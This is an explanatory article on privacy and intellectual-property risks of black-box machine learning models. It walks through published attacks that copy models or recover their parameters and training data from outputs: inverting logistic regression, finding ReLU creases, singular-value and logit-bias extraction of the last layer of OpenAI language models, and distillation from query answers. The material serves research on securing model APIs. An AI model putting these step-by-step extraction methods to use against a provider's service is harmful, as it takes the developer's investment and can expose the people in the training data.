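# Privacy and intellectual-property risks of black-box machine learning models

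## What a model reveals when it answers questions

A black-box machine learning model is one that people can use but cannot inspect. A user sends it an input, such as a photograph or a question, and receives an output. The company running the model keeps everything else on its own computers, including the numbers that make up the model and the data used to build it. Most leading commercial AI systems work this way, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. This secrecy gives less protection than one might expect, both to the company's investment and to the people whose data went into the model. Every output depends on the hidden numbers, which in turn depend on the data, and researchers have used outputs alone to copy models and to recover pieces of the data behind them.

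An owner who charges for each query to a model wants many people to send queries but also needs to keep the model secret. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described this tension when such services were new. A person has *black-box access* if they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the parameters, code or training data. The *target model* is the deployed model that this person tries to copy or extract data from.

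### Training, parameters and queries

Suppose a hospital builds a small program that guesses whether a patient has a cold, flu or pneumonia from their body temperature and the number of days they have been ill. To score each illness, the program multiplies the temperature by one number and the days by another, then adds the two results and a third number. The three numbers for each of the three illnesses, nine in all, are the model's parameters. A program like this, which sorts inputs into categories, is called a classifier.

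Training is the search for good values of the nine parameters. The hospital starts with arbitrary values and runs the program on old records in which a doctor has already entered the diagnosis. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the program was. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis, so a probability of 70.5% gives a loss of 0.35 and a probability of 3.5% gives a loss of 3.35. An algorithm then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Even if the hospital later locks the records away, their influence remains in the parameters, which would normally have come out slightly different if one patient's record had been missing.

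A query is a single use of the trained model that leaves its parameters unchanged. For example, a user enters a new patient's measurements and the model returns an answer.

A language model works on the same principle at a much larger scale. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation as softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*)). Here *p* is the text so far, *g* is a large network that turns the text into a list of *h* numbers, **W** is a table of parameters that turns those numbers into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. In the smallest version of LLaMA, a model from Meta, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so **W**, which is only the last layer, holds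 about 131 million parameters. To write a sentence, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. It is trained on authors' sentences, as the hospital's model was trained on patient records, but nobody has to enter diagnoses because the next token in an existing document serves as the correct answer.

### Levels of output

The hospital has to decide how much of the calculation to send back. The raw scores are called *logits*. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and the illness with the highest probability becomes the label. Here are four invented patients, with figures in the order cold, flu, pneumonia:

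| Patient | Logits | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −1 | 70.5%, 26.0%, 3.5% | cold |
| B | 2, −1, 1 | 70.5%, 3.5%, 26.0% | cold |
| C | 5, 4, 2 | 70.5%, 26.0%, 3.5% | cold |
| D | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | cold |

An observer who gets only labels sees "cold" for all four patients and cannot tell them apart. If the hospital adds the probability of the winning label, the observer can distinguish D from the rest. If it returns all the probabilities, the observer can also distinguish B, whose second most likely diagnosis is pneumonia, whereas A's is flu. Only the logits distinguish A from C. All of C's scores are exactly 3 higher than A's, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces.

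In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe the same levels of output, plus one for services that return the few most likely labels with their scores. They expect an attacker to do better at each higher level. Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference for the simple models they studied in 2016. Copying took up to 100 times more queries when a service returned only labels, the minimum output, without confidence values. The copies still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, so withholding those values did not prevent copying.

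A language model's basic output is text, which is a sequence of chosen tokens, each equivalent to a label. Some providers also offer log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists an option to receive them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. That is a small fraction of a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 tokens. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model that returned the full set of logits.

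Many recent models also produce a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might write that 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, that 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and that 147 is exactly seven times 21, before answering 21. The answer alone doesn't show how to find it, but the trace gives anyone training another model on the exchange the method as well as the result.

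Providers differ on whether to give customers a model's reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, customers receive either a summary of the trace or an empty field, and no display setting returns the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with a summary on request, and Google provides only summaries for its Gemini models. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the trace alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* guide, and an older DeepSeek guide told users they could "view, display, and distill" it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts traces because the people behind unauthorized copying campaigns especially want them.

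### Who has something to lose

The developer has paid for data, computing and engineering, and wants to earn that money back. A rival with a good copy of the model can undercut the developer's price, and a customer with one can stop paying. Secrecy also matters for the security of some models. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through.

The people whose records or writing were used to train a model have a separate stake. Patients may not want anyone to find out that they were in the hospital's records, and a novelist may object if a model can reproduce her chapters. Sometimes an output is itself a statistic about people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues note that in a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, the confidence value reflects a count of training records on the same path. If seven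 former patients ended up at one branch and six of them had flu, the output for a new patient there is flu with 86% confidence.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the recovery of training data as a form of model extraction because the data is information taken out of the model. This classification has some merit, but the developer's interest in secrecy and the patients' interest in privacy can be harmed separately. A developer may voluntarily give up secrecy by publishing a model's parameters, without the patients in the records having agreed to any disclosure. A thief can also copy the hospital's classifier well enough to compete with it without learning anything about a particular patient.

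Many methods for inferring a model's training data work better with access to its parameters, so an attacker may first build a copy of the model and then study the copy. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance, as opposed to theft.

### What an attacker might want

The most ambitious goal is to recover a model's exact parameters, but for many models, including common kinds of neural network, no number of queries can reveal them. For example, adding 3 to the constant for each of the three illnesses in the hospital's classifier leaves every probability the same, so an observer who sees only probabilities cannot know which version the hospital has. Larger networks have more parameters that can be changed together without affecting the outputs. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, multiplying everything going into a unit by a positive number and dividing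 everything coming out of it by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. The best an outsider can hope for is a *functionally equivalent* model, one that gives the same output as the target on every possible input.

Most attackers would settle for less, and then it matters what kind of likeness they are after. *Accuracy* is how often the copy gives the correct answer. *Fidelity* is how often it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. If O(x) is the target's label for an input x, Ô(x) is the copy's label and y is the truth, then:

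- accuracy = probability that Ô(x) = y
- fidelity = probability that Ô(x) = O(x)

Suppose the hospital's model is right about 90 patients out of 100. A copy that repeats all 100 of its answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that gets every patient right has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the ten patients the target got wrong. No copy can have 100% of both unless the target is perfect. A rival clinic selling diagnoses wants accuracy, while the spammer wants fidelity because he is looking for the filter's mistakes.

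Two further goals concern the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to find out whether it was in the training set. The answer can be damaging. If a clinic trained its model only on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack can work because training lowers the model's loss on the records in the training set, so the model is often more confident about them than about similar records it wasn't trained on. In *reconstruction*, the attacker doesn't have the record and tries to extract it from the model. This is possible to the extent that the model's parameters encode particular examples, which researchers call memorization.

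### Distillation

The usual way to get a copy with similar behaviour or accuracy is *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Owners of large models first used it to make smaller versions of their own models that worked nearly as well and were less expensive to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006 work by Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models.

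Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard form. They argued that a model's knowledge is its mapping from inputs to outputs, not the parameter values people usually equate it with, and that this knowledge can be moved into a differently built model. Much of it lies in the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone omits this difference.

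Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them first. They divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, which gives Patient A probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. At T = 5 the same logits give 42.2%, 34.6% and 23.2%. The order is unchanged, but the student gets a much stronger signal about how the illnesses compare. The student trains at the same high temperature until its probabilities match the teacher's, then runs at T = 1. The inputs need no correct labels, since the teacher supplies the answers. An outsider who sees all the probabilities can also soften them, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one.

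On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened output probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognized most of the 3s in the test, and got 98.6% of them right after they adjusted a single parameter. They chose that adjustment using the test images, which inflates the figure. Even so, the smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large one assigned to images of other digits.

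Hinton and colleagues owned their teacher model and could read its logits. An outsider usually gets less detailed output and may have to pay for each answer, but can run the same training procedure without anyone's permission.

### Why hiding the parameters is not enough

A model's answers are useful only because they depend on the parameters it learned in training, so they also reveal something about those parameters. A provider can round the probabilities, withhold them or add noise to give an attacker less information, but honest customers then get less information too. A doctor, for instance, may want to know that pneumonia was the second most likely diagnosis.

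Commercial language models have already leaked in this way. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to the kind of slack described above, for under $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated an undisclosed dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo to be about 4,096, for under $1,000.

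A model's answers do not necessarily reveal everything inside it. An attacker who recovers one layer of a language model has only a small part of it. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks resist full recovery because they behave unusually on only a minute fraction of inputs, which an attacker has to find. If that fraction depends on three image pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, the search can take around 17 million queries, and every additional pixel multiplies that by 256. These networks are worst cases constructed for the proof, and real models may be easier to recover. How much leaks depends on the model, the level of detail in its output and the number of queries the attacker can make.

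The remaining questions are whether and how closely an outsider can copy a model through its answers, whether an outsider can infer what was in its training data, and what privacy a developer can guarantee to the people in that data. Differential privacy, for example, puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result.

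## Recovering a model's parameters from its outputs

An outsider can calculate the parameters of some simple models exactly, using school algebra. Tramèr and colleagues started with logistic regression, a model that gives the probability of one of two outcomes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p* with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). An attacker who sees *p* can reverse this step by calculating *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so every answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are the minimum needed to recover them all.

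Take a model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5:

| Query | Probability returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | first weight + bias = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | second weight + bias = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the other two lines recovers 2 and −1. Repeating the calculation with the three-decimal probabilities in the table gives 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498, so rounding makes the attacker's results only slightly less precise.

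Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to extract models trained on six two-outcome datasets, two of them synthetic. At Google's 2016 prices, that came to less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to extract than one trained on a hundred with the same number of inputs. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. Extracting one that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

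Each endpoint of a decision tree has its own confidence value, which is often distinctive enough to identify the endpoint. Tramèr and colleagues used these values to recover trees, which have no formula to invert. They changed one input at a time and noted when the value changed, which let them work out the conditions at each branch. Recovering two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

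A neural network's outputs also give equations for its parameters, but these are much harder to solve. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, the team collected 11,125 outputs and searched numerically for parameters that fitted them. The copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test cases. Such a search can find parameters that fit well but aren't equivalent to the target's, so researchers who wanted exact recovery looked for ways to exploit the network's structure.

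### Finding the corners in a neural network

The ReLU unit is a very common component of neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Its graph stays at zero up to a corner, then rises in a straight line. The output of a network of these units is a surface of flat facets joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one unit switches on or off.

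Jagielski and colleagues used the creases to recover networks with a single layer of ReLU units between input and output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to several layers. The attacker chooses a straight line through the space of possible inputs and measures the slope of the output at two points on it. If the slopes differ, there is a crease between the points, and the attacker locates it by repeatedly halving the interval. The attacker then measures the slope with respect to each input variable on both sides of the crease. Every other unit contributes equally to both sides, so the difference between the two slopes is the weight going into the unit that switches at the crease multiplied by the weight coming out of it.

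Suppose a unit has the same weights as before, 2 and −1, with a bias of 0.5, and the network multiplies its output by 3. The crease is the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, which passes through the point (0, 0.5). The unit contributes slopes of 0 and 0 on one side of the crease and 6 and −3 on the other, so the attacker learns that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Since the weighted sum plus the bias is zero at (0, 0.5), the attacker also learns that the weights and bias are in the ratio 2 to −1 to 0.5.

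The attacker still needs to find the unit's overall sign. A unit with weights −2 and 1 and a bias of −0.5 has its crease in the same place as the unit with the opposite signs, but it is on where that unit is off. To tell them apart in a simple network, the attacker moves this unit's value slightly up and slightly down while holding the other units' values still, and sees which move changes the output. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and repeat the process on the second layer.

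Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit-reading network with about 100,000 parameters from its outputs, using roughly three million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output was within about 0.00000003 of the original's on every input. The researchers compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages, sees them encrypted and tries to work out the key. Unlike ciphers, which cryptographers spent decades designing to withstand such attacks, neural networks are designed to be accurate.

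The attack relies on assumptions that strongly favor the attacker, who knows how many layers the network has and how large they are, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output at 64-bit precision.

### Parameters that no query can reveal

Even a perfect attack leaves some parameters undetermined. In the example above, the attacker cannot distinguish weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3 from weights of 6 and −3, a bias of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, because the two sets differ only by the rescaling described in the previous section. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged. A unit that never switches on could have almost any weights. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can determine even less, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which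 label scores highest.

These symmetries do little to protect the owner, since all the versions behave identically and a thief can use any of them. Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth S-shaped units determine its architecture and weights, apart from such symmetries. In practice, the obstacles to recovering them are the number of queries and the amount of computing required. Confirming that a copy is exact can also be hard. Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of parameters, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

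### Deeper networks and answers without scores

For deeper networks, the time the 2020 attack needed to find signs grew exponentially, in the general case, with the number of units. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) showed how to find the signs in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers.

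That result was incomplete because the experiments assumed that the attacker had already recovered the weights except for their signs. Later tests found that this earlier step failed beyond the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to two causes. In deep layers, the attacker often had too few independent equations, and creases from even deeper layers could be mistaken for creases in the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they ran the first end-to-end polynomial-time attack. It recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of only eight units each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's.

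Parameters are harder to recover when the model returns only labels, without scores. An attacker can still find the boundary where the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", and that boundary bends wherever a unit in the network switches on or off. Researchers presented a polynomial-time attack based on these bends in 2025, though for trained networks they tested the step that determines each unit's sign with access to the network's internals. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that some units are on for nearly every input, so an attacker rarely sees them switch, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposes inferring such units from their effects on later layers.

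In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers used labels alone to extract trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on the images a customer would send. The result does show that parameters can be recovered even when the scores are hidden. For now, owners can take more reassurance from the small size of the networks extracted than from hiding the scores.

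### The last layer of a language model

In their 2024 attack on commercial language models, Carlini and colleagues worked from the output layer instead of using creases. The logits for a prompt *p* are **W** · *g*(*p*), where **W** is the last layer's weight matrix and *g*(*p*) is a list of *h* hidden numbers. The attack exploits the fact that *h*, the model's width, is far smaller than the vocabulary.

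Here is a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of **W**, one for each token, are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

C's logits are exactly twice B's minus A's. Any further prompt's logits will also be some combination of A's and B's, because each prompt's logits come from two hidden numbers. Without seeing the hidden vectors, an attacker can therefore conclude that each contains two numbers.

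Let **Q** be the matrix whose columns are the logit vectors from *n* prompts, and **H** the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors. Then **Q** = **W** · **H**. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of **Q** is at most *h*. If **W** has rank *h*, the rank of **Q** reaches *h* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, and then stops rising.

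Computers round their numbers, so in practice no logit vector is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues handled this with singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that writes **Q** as **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ. The entries of **Σ**, the singular values, measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. For the toy model they are about 14.2, 3.5 and 0. For a real model they fall sharply after the *h*th, and the attacker estimates the width *h* by finding this drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the estimate was 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, the estimate was 757, which is the number of directions the model actually uses at its normal precision.

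The same calculation yields the last layer, **W**, in scrambled form. **U** · **Σ** equals **W** · **G**, where **G** is an *h* by *h* matrix that the attacker doesn't know. The toy model shows why without any decomposition. Placing A's and B's logits side by side gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which equals **W** multiplied by a matrix whose columns are the two secret hidden vectors.

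No number of queries can fully separate **W** from the unknown transformation **G**, because the earlier layers could contain the reverse of **G** and every output would be the same. In the smallest LLaMA model, **G** would have about 16.8 million entries, against 131 million in **W**. Carlini and colleagues proved that in typical language models the unavoidable ambiguity is only a kind of rotation, which would leave roughly half as many numbers unknown, but they had no efficient way to narrow **G** down to a rotation.

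### From log-probabilities to OpenAI's models

All this assumes that the attacker can see the logits, which commercial services did not return. OpenAI's interface did return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had an option called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model from using a certain word. Together, the two features revealed the rest. If a customer adds a large number B to the score of token *i*, the token jumps into the top five, where its log-probability *y*ᵢ appears next to that of some reference token, *y*ᵣ. The softmax total is the same for both and cancels, leaving

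zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to the reference token, which is all the attack needs. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried it on five models that were available in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
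| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The team extracted the full layer only from Ada and Babbage, to keep the larger models' weights secure. After allowing for **G**, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths.

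Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. From this they guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only increase the number of large singular values. They also guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters for each token, as other models of that width do. Outsiders could not check either number because the true width was still secret.

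Finlayson and colleagues were less worried about their findings than Carlini and colleagues were. The set of outputs that a model can produce works as a signature, because two different models are very unlikely to share one. A customer could use it to check which model a service is running. If only the logits change, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature also changes, the last layer has changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers might want to leave the interface open so that customers can make these checks, and doubted that a competitor could use the leaked information to build a better model.

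### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer is easy to recover because it is linear. The earlier layers include nonlinear operations, so the rank argument does not apply to them, and the attacker knows the hidden vectors only up to an unknown linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to these layers. The last layer is also a small part of the model, with about 2% of the parameters in the smallest LLaMA.

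The ReLU attacks cannot directly continue from there. They need inputs that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Many language models also use smooth units, which lack the corners these attacks look for, and all the leading models are far larger than any that researchers have fully recovered.

Recent work has begun to overcome some of these obstacles. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies a simplified version of attention, the component that lets a language model relate words to one another, and disclaims any immediate practical use. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) goes further and recovers a complete block, including attention and smooth units, up to its symmetries. It also describes another 2026 method that works on several layers at once. But this research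 is still far from copying the parameters of a commercial model. The single-block attack uses queries without the usual encoding of word order, and even the smallest LLaMA has 32 blocks.

### What interfaces still expose

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. The most direct fix is to remove logit bias, but this annoys customers who use it. A milder fix is to prevent customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the extra expense.

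A slower version of the leak remains. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's interface still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the top token in mid-2025. A customer could use logit bias to raise another token's score until the model chose it, and the size of the increase would show how far that token had been behind the top one. OpenAI still offers log-probabilities for some of its models.

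This method does not work on an interface that returns only text, with no scores, and doesn't let users set a logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak them. A rival who wants the model's abilities rather than its parameters can still train a new model on its text outputs.

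## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

A rival clinic can copy the hospital's diagnostic model without knowing its nine parameters. It can send descriptions of patients to the model, save the resulting diagnoses and train its own program on them. This is distillation without the hospital's permission. For language models, Zhao and colleagues divide the work into writing queries, collecting answers and training the student model. The copier then has to test how good the student is.

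### From queries to a copy

The clinic can use real patient records as queries, or made-up temperatures and durations, which are free. It can also choose each query based on earlier answers, for example by concentrating on temperatures where the diagnosis changes from cold to flu. Each query and its answer become one training example.

Training then searches for the student that disagrees with the target as little as possible:

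student = the model S that minimizes Σᵢ loss(S(xᵢ), O(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a query, O(xᵢ) is the target's answer, and S is any model the copier can train.

If the target returns probabilities, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the student's. For Patient A, the hospital's model gave 70.5% for cold, 26.0% for flu and 3.5% for pneumonia. A student that gives 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.858. The loss is lowest, at 0.714, when the student matches the target's probabilities exactly. The difference of 0.144 measures how far the student's probabilities are from the target's. If the hospital returned only the label "cold", training would instead push the student toward 100% for cold.

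A language model's answer is a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the loss adds up over them:

loss = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position in the target's answer, the student receives the question x and the answer so far, and predicts the next token. The loss is high if the student gave a low probability to the token that the target wrote next. This is the usual way to train a language model, except that the training documents are the target's answers.

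To measure fidelity, the clinic sends the target some queries that were kept out of the student's training and counts how often the two models agree. To measure accuracy, it needs correct diagnoses from another source, such as a doctor. Without them, the clinic can find out how closely the student matches the hospital's model, but not how often either model is right.

### How many queries a copy takes

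Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that computer scientists had already studied this problem as active learning. In active learning, an algorithm chooses examples for an expert to label and tries to request as few labels as possible. If the algorithm may invent its own examples, it can also serve as an extraction attack, with the target model providing the labels instead of the expert.

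Their definition assumes that the copier knows which family of models the target belongs to, but not which member it is. The copier sends at most q queries, where q is the attack's query complexity, and produces a copy. The attack succeeds with error ε and confidence γ if, for every target in the family, the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least γ.

In the simplest family of models, each model has one secret number between 0 and 1. It answers "no" to any input below the number and "yes" to any input above it. A copier who asks about 0.5 learns which half contains the number, and can then ask about the middle of that half. After 20 queries, the remaining interval is 1/2²⁰ wide, less than one millionth. A copier limited to random inputs would need about a million, because an input helps only if it falls inside the remaining interval. In general, locating the number to within ε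 takes about log₂(1/ε) queries by halving and about 1/ε with random inputs.

Models with more inputs can be almost as easy to copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a model that sorts images of digits into two groups using 64 inputs and a flat boundary. Using only the model's labels, they found the direction of the boundary to within 0.0001 in 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. Solving equations, as in the previous section, would take about 65 queries, but only if the service returned scores. When they made the model give the wrong label at random 40% of the time, the attack still worked but took 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65.

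Other functions can't be copied this way. A *pseudorandom function* uses a short secret key to turn each input into an output that looks like a series of coin tosses. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build one in the 1980s. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Someone without the key can choose a million inputs, see the outputs and do no better than chance at predicting the output for a new input. Doing better would let them tell the function from real coin tosses, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out for anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. A neural network can compute such a function, so some small, fast black boxes can't be copied by training on their answers.

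They wouldn't make good products, though. A commercial model is useful because its answers follow patterns, which its developer found by training on a finite number of examples. A copier with similar inputs could repeat the process using the target's answers as labels. But the copier may not have similar inputs or enough computing power, and a useful model may still be unpredictable on some of its inputs. No theorem establishes that every black box can be copied or that a useful one is safe, and the remaining evidence comes from attempts to copy models.

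### Early copies of classifiers

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested how little someone needs to know about a model to copy it. They trained four image classifiers, for everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. They sent each classifier 60,000 random pictures from large public collections and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. The copies reached 81% to 96% of the original classifiers' accuracy. The bird classifier was right 76.5% of the time and its copy 68.0%, although the categories in the pictures sent included only about 1% of the 200 bird species. They also copied a commercial service that describes faces, reaching 76% to 82% of its performance for $30 in queries.

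Choosing queries well saved money when a pool of 2.2 million pictures included the target's own training images. A program that learned which kinds of picture to send then needed 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier as well as random selection did with 60,000. Without those images, the savings were mostly small.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) pointed out that the attack assumes, among other things, that the target returns every probability and that the copier can start from a public, pretrained network. The first assumption mattered for the 256-category object classifier. When it returned only labels, the copies had 76% to 84% of the original accuracy. Researchers still use the procedure as a standard attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

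Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that queries used to copy a text model don't have to make sense. BERT is a language model that Google had released to the public, and many companies adapted it to particular tasks. The researchers copied several adapted versions by sending random strings of words, one of which began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance". They also tried queries built from Wikipedia text.

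| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 random | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 67,349 Wikipedia | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 Wikipedia | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 Wikipedia | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
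| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 Wikipedia | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The $5 copy's accuracy makes it look better than it is, since always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. Hiding the probabilities lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. This drop is much smaller than the object classifier's, probably because a label leaves out less information when there are only two or three possible labels.

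Training on nonsense works because the copy, like its target, starts from BERT, so it already has a general grasp of English and only has to learn the task. The copy resembles its target mainly on ordinary inputs. On a task of finding answers in a passage, its answers scored 87 out of 100 for overlap with the target's on ordinary questions, but only 59 on scrambled ones like those it had trained on. There was little to learn from the scrambled questions, since five versions of the target that differed only in their random starting points scored just 53 against one another on them.

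In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat from model-copying attacks. In the paper's experiments, the copier's success depended mostly on already having data similar to the target's training data, and hardly at all on clever queries. A copier with such data uses the target mainly to label it, and other ways of labeling may be cheaper.

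Paying people through Amazon to label a standard set of 60,000 small images would cost about $2,400. A copying attack that generates its own images needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. A copier who already has 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query before copying cost more than labelling. This argument from labelling costs is good for everyday pictures, which almost anyone can label. It is weaker when the labels come from eye specialists, and weaker still when the answer is a page of correct computer code.

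### Copying style without ability

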